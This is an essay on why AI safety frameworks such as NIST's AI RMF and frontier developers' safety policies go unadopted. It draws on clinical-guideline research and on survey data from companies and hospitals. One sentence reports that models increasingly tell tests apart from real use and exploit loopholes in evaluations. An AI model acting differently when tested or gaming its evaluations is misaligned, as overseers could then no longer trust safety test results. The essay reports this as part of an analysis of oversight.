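# Why AI Safety Frameworks Go Unadopted and What Implementation Science Predicts

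## What are AI safety frameworks, and what counts as adopting one?

An AI safety framework is a document that describes how an organisation should find, assess, reduce and oversee the risks of AI systems. Governments and standards bodies write some for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and the developers of the most capable models write others for themselves. Companies also sign joint safety pledges. Many organisations now endorse such guidance, but far fewer have published anything that would let an outsider check whether they follow it.

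Medicine has had the same problem for decades. Clinical guidelines are recommendations for care that professional or public bodies issue, normally after reviewing the evidence. Doctors can know and approve of a guideline but go on treating patients as before. Implementation science studies how people come to use proven practices in routine work, or fail to, and has terms for the stages between hearing of a recommendation and following it every time.

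### The documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its general framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is voluntary and is intended for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. That includes both a firm that builds a credit-scoring model and a bank that buys it.

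NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, staff training, an inventory of AI systems, and a clear record of who is responsible for what. *Map* means working out what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, then making an initial decision about whether to go ahead. *Measure* means testing the system before deployment and regularly afterwards. *Manage* means using those measurements to monitor and respond to risks.

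NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves much to the organisations that use it. Its actions are not a checklist, organisations may choose among its categories, and NIST sets no level of acceptable risk. A firm that applies three categories and a firm that applies all of them can both truthfully say they use the framework, which makes adopters hard to count. The text is also being revised. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Terminology is changing too. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

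ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, roughly the policies, responsibilities and routines that surround the technology, and for continually improving that system (ISO/IEC, 2023). It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services. The British Standards Institution's page *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as certifiable, so an outside auditor can examine an organisation against the requirements and issue a certificate. A certificate is better evidence of adoption than a press release, but it covers the management system and does not show that staff tested any particular model well.

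A frontier safety framework is a much narrower document, in which a developer of the most capable models sets out how it will handle the catastrophic risks of its own products. Companies give these documents various titles, such as "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve of them, all published after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024.

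The ideal framework that Stelling and colleagues use as their yardstick centers on a pair of thresholds. The first is a measurable sign that a model has gained a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. The second is the level of protection required once the model has that capability, such as how hard the model must be to steal or how reliably filters must stop dangerous requests. If the company cannot reach the required protection, it pauses development or deployment until it can. Both thresholds should follow from a stated risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. The published frameworks are looser than this. Many use words like "severe" without any measurable condition, and phrases like "may consider" where the ideal framework would require the company to stop.

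Joint pledges are shorter texts that several companies sign together. At Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish its own framework and set thresholds for intolerable risk, so the pledge's first visible result was more documents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier framework in 2025. It adds that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

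### From publication to practice

By the 1990s medical bodies were issuing many more guidelines than before, but paying little attention to whether they were used. Freed, Pathman and colleagues (1998), in *Adopting Immunization Recommendations*, wrote that many guidelines remained unfamiliar to physicians and had little effect on practice, citing among other work a 1987 study of the US National Institutes of Health's programme for reaching consensus on treatments. In a survey they describe, 12 organisations that wrote or used guidelines put less emphasis on getting them used than on developing them, although insurers and care providers, who had to work with the guidelines, did more than the specialist societies. By that logic a frontier developer, which writes its own framework, ought to find it easier to follow than a bank finds NIST's, though the developer is also free to write an undemanding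 one.

Implementation science studies the neglected problem of getting people to follow guidance. Its researchers look for barriers, meaning anything in a person, organisation, rule or setting that makes following guidance less likely. They also test implementation strategies, which are actions to get guidance used, such as training, reminders, feedback or a legal duty.

Childhood vaccines were a good place to study the problem because giving a vaccine is simple, nearly every doctor who treats children is trained to do it, and each injection is recorded in the patient's chart. Medical societies had assumed that doctors would agree with new vaccine recommendations and adopt them. Pathman, Konrad and colleagues (1996) tested this assumption in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance*. In their model, a physician first learns that a guideline exists (awareness),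 then accepts its reasoning (agreement), then decides to use it (adoption), and finally follows it regularly and at the appropriate times (adherence). They mailed questionnaires to 3,014 family physicians and paediatricians in nine US states, and about two thirds replied. The questions covered hepatitis B vaccine for all infants and a newer type of whooping cough vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses.

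| Share of responding physicians | Aware | Agreed | Adopted | Adhered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | 98.4% | 70.4% | 77.7% | 30.1% |
| Newer whooping cough vaccine | 89.8% | 66.5% | 46.3% | 35.2% |

Doctors dropped out at different stages for the two recommendations. For hepatitis B, the largest drop came after adoption. Only about 39% of adopters went on to adhere, assuming everyone who adhered had also adopted. On the same assumption, about 76% of adopters adhered to the whooping cough vaccine recommendation, and most of the drop-off came earlier. A campaign to persuade doctors would therefore have missed the larger part of the hepatitis B problem. Doctors reported their own behavior, so true adherence may well be lower for both.

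Small losses at each step also add up. Freed and colleagues point out that if 95% of physicians pass each of the four steps, only about 80% end up adhering (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

The steps usually occur in order, with some exceptions. About 88% of physicians fitted the model at every step for hepatitis B and 91% for whooping cough, but 11% had adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it. Freed and colleagues attribute this to pressure from parents and to what other doctors in the community were doing. The model therefore shows where people drop out, but the reasons need separate study.

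For AI, the path needs one more step, sustainment, which is continued use after the initial effort or attention has ended. Pathman's model has no such step, and Freed and colleagues saw minimal risk that a physician would abandon a guideline after taking it up. That assumption is plausible for a vaccine given at a fixed point in the schedule of infant check-ups, but much less so for a company that can rewrite its own rules. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification.

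Two further terms, endorsement and fidelity, are separate from the path. Endorsement is a public statement of support, such as a signature, a pledge or a published policy. A company can endorse a framework that hardly anyone inside it has read, or follow one closely without endorsing it. Fidelity is the degree to which people carry out a practice as designed, in content, amount and quality. A doctor who gives every infant the vaccine, but at half the intended dose, has perfect adherence and poor fidelity.

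### One promise, step by step

Suppose a company publishes a framework in which it promises to test every new model, before release, for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows what would place the company at each point.

| Term | State of the company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | It has made the promise in public | The signed pledge or published framework |
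| Awareness | The people who build and release models know of the promise and what it covers | Training records; interviews with release managers |
| Agreement | They accept the reasons for testing and think it worth the delay | A confidential staff survey; internal discussion of the reasons |
| Adoption | It has decided to test, and has done so at least once | A budget, a named person in charge, and one set of results dated before a release |
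| Adherence | It tests each time the promise applies | A full list of releases beside the date of each test |
| Fidelity | The tests match their design | The protocol, the hours spent, the exact version tested, an outside reviewer's check |
| Sustainment | It still tests years later, with new staff and a rival about to launch | The same records over several years and several revisions of the framework |

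An outsider can usually see the top row and perhaps some test results. Nearly everything else sits in company files.

Adherence is the share of applicable occasions on which an organisation follows a recommendation, so it depends on which occasions are counted as applicable. (Pathman's survey counted physicians, which is a cruder measure.) If a company releases six models in a year and tests four of them first, its adherence is 67%. If it classes the other two as minor updates that its promise doesn't cover, its adherence rises to 100% with no change in conduct. The same problem arises with models that a company uses internally for months and never releases. And if the written promise is only that the company "may consider" testing, the company cannot break it.

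A developer can also adopt a framework without agreeing with it. It might think the tests are pointless but run them because a large customer insists or because its competitors do. It would still count as an adopter, like the doctors who gave in to parents. I would not treat such a company as secure at the last step, though, because the customer may stop insisting.

Fidelity is the hardest row to judge. The core function of a pre-release test, meaning the part that produces its effect, is to give the people who control the release a reason and enough time to change their plans. A report that arrives after the company has fixed the launch date has the form of a test but not that function. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In those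 cases the results altered a release, which is good evidence of adoption, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate of adherence. They also warn that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore repeat last year's protocol exactly and learn less from it. Some adaptation, meaning a change that fits a practice to a new setting or new knowledge, may be necessary to preserve the core function.

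### Who is the adopter?

In Pathman's model, a physician goes through all the steps alone. The same person hears about the vaccine, decides to use it, and gives the injection or at least orders it. Even in medicine, this holds best for small practices, where adoption may take no more than ordering a new product and training a few staff. Freed and colleagues note that in a larger practice or a health maintenance organisation (an American insurer that also provides care), a committee or an outside payer often has to approve the change. Adoption is fast and wide if it approves, but if it refuses, few if any of the doctors adopt the vaccine, whatever they think of it.

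AI companies, like the large practice, divide adoption among several people. An executive signs the pledge, a policy team writes the framework, evaluation staff run the tests, and somebody else decides whether the model ships. "The company has adopted the framework" can refer to what any of them did. NIST's *govern* function has separate items for documenting roles and lines of communication, for training personnel, and for executives taking responsibility for decisions about risk. A company could satisfy the item on training without acting on the one about executives.

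An organisation may sign a safety commitment even though its testers have neither the time nor the model access to fulfil it. Conversely, a few engineers may test every model on their own initiative in a company that never decided to do so, and the testing stops when they leave. Test results also have to reach someone with the power to act on them, and Stelling and colleagues found that many frontier frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

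Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to isolate this problem in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*. They had a language model play four roles at a consumer lender, from senior executive down to the owner of a single system, and apply the NIST framework to difficult cases such as a poorly justified loan refusal. Half the cases involved a conventional model for judging loan risk, and half involved an AI assistant for the staff who assess loans. Across 120 responses, the simulated staff generally had no trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own job, but whether those tasks connected to anyone with the authority to change something varied strongly with role. No real employees took part, a language model also scored the responses, and the researchers say they were not trying to predict how real staff behave. The result is best read as a hypothesis, though it fits what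 Freed and colleagues describe in large medical practices.

This also affects how to read any survey of adoption. A chief risk officer who ticks "yes" beside the NIST framework and an engineer at the same firm who ticks "no" can both be correct, because the officer may be reporting a board decision while the engineer may be describing last week's release.

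## How far are AI safety frameworks followed in practice?

Many organisations now pay some attention to AI safety frameworks. Most large companies that answer surveys on the subject have an AI policy, several leading developers have published a frontier safety framework, and most American hospitals that use predictive AI test at least some of it. There is much less evidence that organisations follow the requirements in their documents every time they apply. The available evidence suggests that practice is partial and uneven.

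The size of the gap depends a good deal on what researchers measure. Some grade the text of a framework, as the non-profit SaferAI does for frontier developers. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, where 17 of 19 frameworks scored 3 or less out of 7 for implementability. Such scores don't show whether anyone follows the frameworks. Researchers can also ask organisations what they do (self-report), look for published proof (disclosure), or observe what happens (conduct). Self-reports probably overstate compliance, as they may have done among the vaccinating doctors. Disclosure can understate or overstate it, because a company may test carefully and publish nothing, or publish a good account of a test that changed nothing. Very little of the available evidence records conduct.

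### Frontier developers

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

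To check these promises, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had published evidence that it had done what the indicator described, so the scores measure disclosure.

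OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple scored lowest (13.3%). The average was 53.3% in the results section of the published conference paper, 54% in its abstract and 52% on the conference's web page for the paper. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

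Some of these points took little effort to earn. Every company reported what its models can do, which it also does to sell them. All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government, whether or not they shared anything about risks there. Many companies passed all four indicators on marking AI-generated audio and images because they make neither, a default pass worth 13 percentage points. Companies did much worse on some of the harder items. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had documented tests covering every area of risk the pledge names.

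Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. If 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, the other five scored at most two out of three, so the average can't exceed 21%.) These scores are weak evidence that the weights are badly protected, because describing defences in detail may help attackers, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three measures, so a company can evidently disclose something. Outsiders cannot tell whether most of the others kept the promise.

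The overall average of 53.3% calls for the same caution, because it could understate or overstate how often companies kept their commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence and still scored badly. But on most indicators, companies earned as much credit for one documented example as for doing the thing every time. Meta also got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two organisations in that field, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

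It is also unclear how often the promises applied. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own current best. Wang and colleagues sensibly scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, but a company whose models never overtook the 2023 frontier could argue that the July text never applied to it.

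Companies' own accounts of their progress tend to be more generous. Salesforce credited itself with encouraging outsiders to find flaws because it pays people who report security bugs, but it did not get the point because it had not specified that the scheme covers its AI systems. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required something further for information sharing. The three-page document containing the commitments does not define what would count as keeping them, and the two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of their first judgments, so neither company was necessarily being dishonest.

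The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent and much broader comparison, covering nine companies and 37 indicators with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using company documents, press reports, test results and a questionnaire that five companies answered. The evidence therefore combines documents, disclosures and self-reports with some reports of what companies did. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

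These overall grades are a weak measure of whether companies follow their frameworks, because they also reflect matters such as military work, user privacy and lobbying on regulation. Some individual findings are more useful. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published a safety framework. Two of the other four, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul commitments. Until they do, there is no published framework to compare their practice with. For the companies that have published, the reviewers found fuller documents than before but weaker promises to pause development.

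The index comes closest to measuring what companies actually do in its section on risk assessment, which covers tests they have run on their current flagship models. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Such testing can still inform a decision about public release, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the early internal use. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI's rivals may be doing better or worse.

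The reviewers could compare policy with reported behavior on whistleblowing. They judged Meta's policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. This evidence depends on somebody complaining and a journalist or court taking an interest, so it can reveal a breach but can't show how common breaches are.

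The index has other limits, several of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. The institute has also long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This matters for judgments such as whether the best company deserves a C+ or a B+, but not for factual findings such as whether Mistral has published a framework.

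Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own. It releases model weights for others to download, and the businesses that use them decide how to adapt and deploy them and what safety controls to add. The objection has some merit for indicators about safeguards around a finished product, which Mistral may not control. It is much weaker for the missing framework, because a developer can set out which capabilities it considers too dangerous to release, and test for them, whatever it later does with the weights. Arguably this matters more for an open model, because the developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

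Outsiders may also be losing some of the evidence they had. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), includes results from a separate index that scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI also checked which test results developers had reported for seven leading models. Nearly all reported results on shared tests of capability, but only Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5, reported results on more than two of nine shared tests of safety and responsibility. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers also run their own tests in-house. A company that disclosed less would therefore get a lower score on a measure like that of Wang and colleagues, even if it were just as careful as before.

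### Businesses that use AI

Nearly all the evidence on ordinary businesses is self-reported. Stanford's AI Index team and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025 in several regions, excluding China. Stanford HAI reports that the share who said their organisation had no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. This measure is slightly indirect because it comes from a question about the effects of such policies, with having none as one possible answer.

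Another survey, *The AI Governance Gap* (2026), found almost the same thing. The AAA-ICDR Institute, part of an American arbitration body, surveyed 500 senior legal, technology and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million, and 87% said their organisations had formal AI governance principles or policies. A written policy is now normal among larger companies, at least those willing to answer questions on the subject.

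The leaders were much less positive about practice. Only 22% told the AAA-ICDR Institute that their governance worked effectively, while 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice. McKinsey used a four-point maturity scale, on which an organisation has developed basic practices (1), is integrating them (2), has everything necessary in place (3), or has a comprehensive system in full operation (4). The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. The typical respondent therefore describes a company that is still putting its practices in place, which is broadly consistent with the AAA-ICDR survey, although the two asked different questions.

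In the McKinsey survey, 33% of organisations cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI, and 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001. More cited the European Union's data protection regulation (60%) and its AI Act (43%). These figures don't show how many organisations use a particular framework, because a company could cite one after borrowing a few definitions. McKinsey added the NIST and ISO/IEC documents to the list only in 2025, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

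The answers to two questions about specific risks are a better clue to practice. Respondents said which risks they considered relevant to their organisation and which they were actively working to reduce. The last column below divides the second figure by the first, assuming that organisations only work on risks they consider relevant.

| Risk | Considered relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2025 | Mitigated as a share of relevant |
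|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 78% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |

Nearly every organisation that worries about inaccurate AI output says it is doing something about it. Inaccuracy is a nuisance to the business, and users notice it quickly. But a third of those worried about AI systems taking unintended actions say they are doing nothing about it. That is a poor result for a risk that grows as companies hand more work to AI agents, although McKinsey first asked about it in 2025 and some companies may have only just begun to consider it.

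The gap between the share of organisations that consider a risk relevant and the share working to reduce it can also narrow when fewer organisations are acting on the risk. This can happen because a company that stops considering the risk relevant no longer counts towards the gap. Between 2024 and 2025, the share that considered privacy a relevant risk fell from 60% to 54%, and the share working to reduce it fell from 46% to 44%, so the gap narrowed from 14 points to 10.

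In the AAA-ICDR survey, 72% of organisations apply governance during development and testing, but only 37% do so when deciding whether a system is ready to deploy. 44% apply it when monitoring systems after deployment, and 4% when retiring them. The low figure at deployment matters most, because that is the last chance to act on a bad test result. When a system misbehaves, only a third of the organisations have a clear process for escalating the problem, and 42% deal with each case informally.

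Of the leaders surveyed, 22% were very confident that their organisations could produce enough evidence of their governance decisions for a regulator, auditor or court, and 72% were somewhat confident. Among organisations that use AI extensively, 61% were very confident. Practice may improve with experience, or organisations with good records may feel able to use more AI. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

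Answers to both surveys also depend on who was asked. The AAA-ICDR Institute found that IT staff take part in decisions about AI governance at 80% of organisations, but legal and compliance staff at only 35%, so a general counsel may know little about the process. Both sponsors have some interest in the results, since McKinsey sells advice on managing AI and the AAA-ICDR Institute asked its respondents what they look for in outside advisers. But more than three quarters of executives admitted that governance does not work reliably, and the true share is unlikely to be much lower, because executives have little reason to make their own companies look worse than they are.

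### Hospitals

Researchers have asked American hospitals what share of their AI models they test, and the answers are the closest thing to a rate of adherence. These are predictive models that estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate or to return to hospital soon after going home. A model trained on one group of patients may do worse on another, so a hospital needs to check it against its own data. This sort of testing falls under *measure* in NIST's framework, although a hospital may well do it without having heard of NIST.

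About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures come from Nong and colleagues' analysis of a yearly questionnaire that the American Hospital Association sends to every hospital in the country. McDill (2025) summarised the analysis for the University of Minnesota in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy and biases*. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for the US health department, adds data from 2024 and separates hospitals that test most of their models from those that test only some.

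| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | At least some models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Evaluated for bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitored or evaluated after deployment | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

The 44% that Nong and colleagues report for bias matches the figure here for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. The university announced that fewer than half of hospitals had evaluated their tools for bias, which is fair if "evaluated" means evaluated consistently. But nearly three quarters had evaluated at least one model, so the same questionnaire could be used to argue either that hospitals neglect testing or that they don't.

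*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that in 2024 only 46.7% of hospitals checked accuracy, checked for bias and carried out monitoring for most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of the three consistently. The sample includes some hospitals whose models run outside the electronic patient record, which may be why its separate rates for accuracy, bias and monitoring are also a few points below those in the table. The share of hospitals that test their predictive AI is therefore 82% on the most generous reading and about 47% on the most demanding, which is the relevant figure for a framework that requires testing before use and monitoring afterwards.

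Practice seems to be improving. The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most models for bias rose by 13 points in a year, while the share that evaluated any barely moved. This suggests that hospitals already testing a few models extended testing to the rest, and that few hospitals began testing for the first time. However, different hospitals may have answered each year, and the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. Chang and colleagues adjusted for known differences such as size and location, but this can't rule out the possibility that hospitals with good testing were more likely to reply.

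In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias, and 18% did not know whether anyone had monitored them after deployment. Most of the others answered yes, and only about 3% to 5% reported no testing at all. The chief information officer usually fills in the questionnaire, but only 41% of hospitals hold IT staff accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Many leave it to a special committee or to the heads of clinical departments. Some respondents who don't know may therefore work in hospitals where somebody else tests every model. Even so, if the person who knows most about a hospital's IT has never seen a test result, the results probably don't influence how the hospital runs its systems.

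The questionnaire's self-reported adherence rates also don't measure fidelity, meaning how good the testing was. A hospital that spent months comparing predictions with outcomes for different groups of patients gives the same answer as one that looked over a few hundred records in an afternoon.

Small, rural and independent hospitals do less testing than large ones that belong to a hospital group, though they may need it most. Nong, quoted by McDill, explains that richer hospitals can often build models for their own patients and test them in-house, while poorer ones buy products that developers may have designed for very different patients. A respectable national average can therefore hide a lack of testing at the hospitals most at risk of using a model that doesn't suit their patients.

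These figures are also going out of date quickly. They describe predictive models in 2024, when about 32% of hospitals used generative AI, which writes text such as consultation notes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) puts the share at 77% in 2025. It reports how hospitals use and obtain these tools, but gives no rates of testing. Everson and colleagues had found that hospitals that tested their predictive models thoroughly were more likely to be planning to use generative AI within a year than to be using it already, so the most careful hospitals may have started later than many others. If a hospital tested ten tools in 2024 and tests ten again after doubling the number it uses, its rate of testing has halved.

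## Why do clinicians not follow guidelines they know and accept?

*Clinicians' attitudes to clinical practice guidelines*, a review of surveys published between 1990 and 2000, found that about 75% of clinicians considered guidelines helpful sources of advice. Many doctors still don't follow them. In *User perceptions of surgical antimicrobial prophylaxis guidelines in orthopaedic surgery*, an orthopaedic surgeon at an Australian hospital said of guidelines on preventive antibiotics, "we're aware of them, but we don't necessarily use them."

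### Where doctors drop out

*Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies that had measured the steps in Pathman's model, from awareness of a recommendation to regular use (adherence). Across 29 recommendations, median adherence was 34%. Some doctors dropped out at every step. The largest loss came between adoption and adherence for drugs and the hepatitis B vaccine, and between awareness and agreement for advice on managing a condition.

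The gap between knowing a guideline and following it can be wide, but its measured size depends on how adherence is defined. *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines* (Widyahening, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 399 general practitioners (GPs) at a conference in Jakarta, covering seven recommendations in Indonesia's national guideline. About 89% of the GPs had heard of the guideline, but only a third said they had read and implemented it. Adherence to the advice on screening people at risk of diabetes was 2%. However, GPs counted as adherent only if they could name a system they used to promote or monitor the recommendation, so a GP who screened every eligible patient from memory would not have counted.

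For two of the seven recommendations, more GPs had adopted the advice than agreed with it. One was to confirm diabetes in patients with classic symptoms with a single blood test at any time of day. Only 41% agreed, and most GPs thought fasting tests were more appropriate, but the single test is easier to do. The other was to use sulfonylureas, an older class of diabetes drug, for patients who are not overweight. Widyahening and colleagues suggest that GPs prescribed them partly because health centres often lacked the alternatives. Some American doctors had likewise adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it.

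### Seven types of barrier

*Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) contains the list of reasons that later researchers have used most. Cabana and colleagues searched English-language research from 1966 to the start of 1998, found 5,658 possible titles, and kept 76 articles that described at least one barrier to following guidelines. These articles contained five qualitative studies and 120 surveys, which had asked doctors 293 questions about barriers. The researchers left out barriers that nobody could change, such as a doctor's age, sex and specialty, and sorted the rest into seven types.

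| Area | Barrier | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not knowing that the guideline exists | 84% of doctors in one survey were unaware of guidelines from the US Preventive Services Task Force |
| Knowledge | Not knowing what it recommends | 89% were unfamiliar with guidelines on exercise tests for the heart |
| Attitude | Disagreeing with it | 91% disagreed with advice on giving ribavirin, an antiviral drug, to children |
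| Attitude | Doubting one's own ability to do it (low self-efficacy) | 65% lacked confidence in teaching patients about nutrition |
| Attitude | Doubting that it will work (low outcome expectancy) | 90% doubted that their efforts to prevent alcohol abuse would succeed |
| Attitude | Habit, or lack of motivation to change | 66% found it hard to change their advice on the position in which babies should sleep |
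| Outside circumstances | Obstacles from patients, the guideline itself or the workplace | A hospital without an anaesthetist on duty day and night may struggle to reduce planned caesareans |

The percentages in the table are the highest that any survey found, and for most barriers the figures varied widely between surveys. Lack of awareness, for example, ranged from 84% for a guideline on asthma to 1% for one on measles vaccination. Only three surveys measured both awareness and familiarity, but in all three, more doctors were unfamiliar with the guideline's content than unaware that it existed.

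Low outcome expectancy can persist even when a recommendation works. Advice from a doctor may raise the share of smokers who quit from 3% to 5%, which would be a large benefit across a country. But a doctor who advises 50 smokers will help only one extra person to quit, and can't tell which one. From the doctor's point of view, nearly all the conversations fail. Pathman's model omits this barrier and low self-efficacy, probably because neither matters much for vaccination.

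Whether outside circumstances get in the way also depends on the task. In 11 of 17 cases, more than 10% of doctors named lack of time as a barrier. But it was not a barrier to referring women for mammograms, which takes much less time than counselling.

Most of the surveys were too narrow to compare barriers. Of the 120, 70 asked about only one type of barrier, and none asked about more than five. A survey that asks only about awareness, for example, can't show that doctors lack time. Responses also depended on whether the question was about guidelines in general or a specific one. At least 10% of doctors disagreed with guidelines in general in 41 of 43 cases, but with a specific guideline in only 29 of 47.

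### Different barriers within one guideline

Two Dutch studies suggest that barriers should be studied for each recommendation, rather than for a guideline as a whole. *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?* (Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues, 2009) describes six focus groups in which 30 GPs discussed 56 recommendations from 12 national guidelines, and sorts their comments using Cabana's categories. GPs disagreed with 68% of the recommendations, usually because they thought the advice didn't suit some of their patients. One pointed out that patients with depression often have an anxiety disorder as well, which leaves the treatment plan unclear. Practical circumstances hindered the use of 52% of the recommendations, gaps in knowledge 46%, and faults in the text, such as unclear advice, 43%.

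Each recommendation had its own combination of barriers. The guideline on urinary tract infections recommends a dipslide test, in which bacteria from the urine grow on a small coated slide. One GP objected that if a patient was tested on a Sunday, someone would have to read the result on Monday. On another recommendation in the guideline, a GP reported usually prescribing something other than the antibiotic Augmentin, which patients tolerated badly. Arranging for someone to read weekend tests would remove the first barrier but not the second.

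To find out how common such barriers were, Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues (2011), in *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, sent a questionnaire to 703 GPs in the south-west of the Netherlands. It covered 16 recommendations from four of the guidelines, and 264 GPs (38%) completed it. Of these, 97% found the national guidelines useful and 94% thought they were based on sound evidence. On average, 77% of GPs said they followed a given recommendation, with a range of 50% to 95% across recommendations.

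The thyroid guideline contained both extremes. Among the GPs who answered questions on it, 95% said they followed the advice on referring patients with a thyroid nodule, and 94% said they followed the advice on treating an underactive thyroid. Only 50% said they followed the advice on treating an overactive thyroid with a combination of drugs, and about half lacked confidence in their ability to do so. The guideline's average of about 80% does not show this difference. The low figure may not indicate a failure, because the recommendation is only for GPs with specific knowledge of thyroid disorders, and a GP who lacks that knowledge acts sensibly by referring the patient to a specialist.

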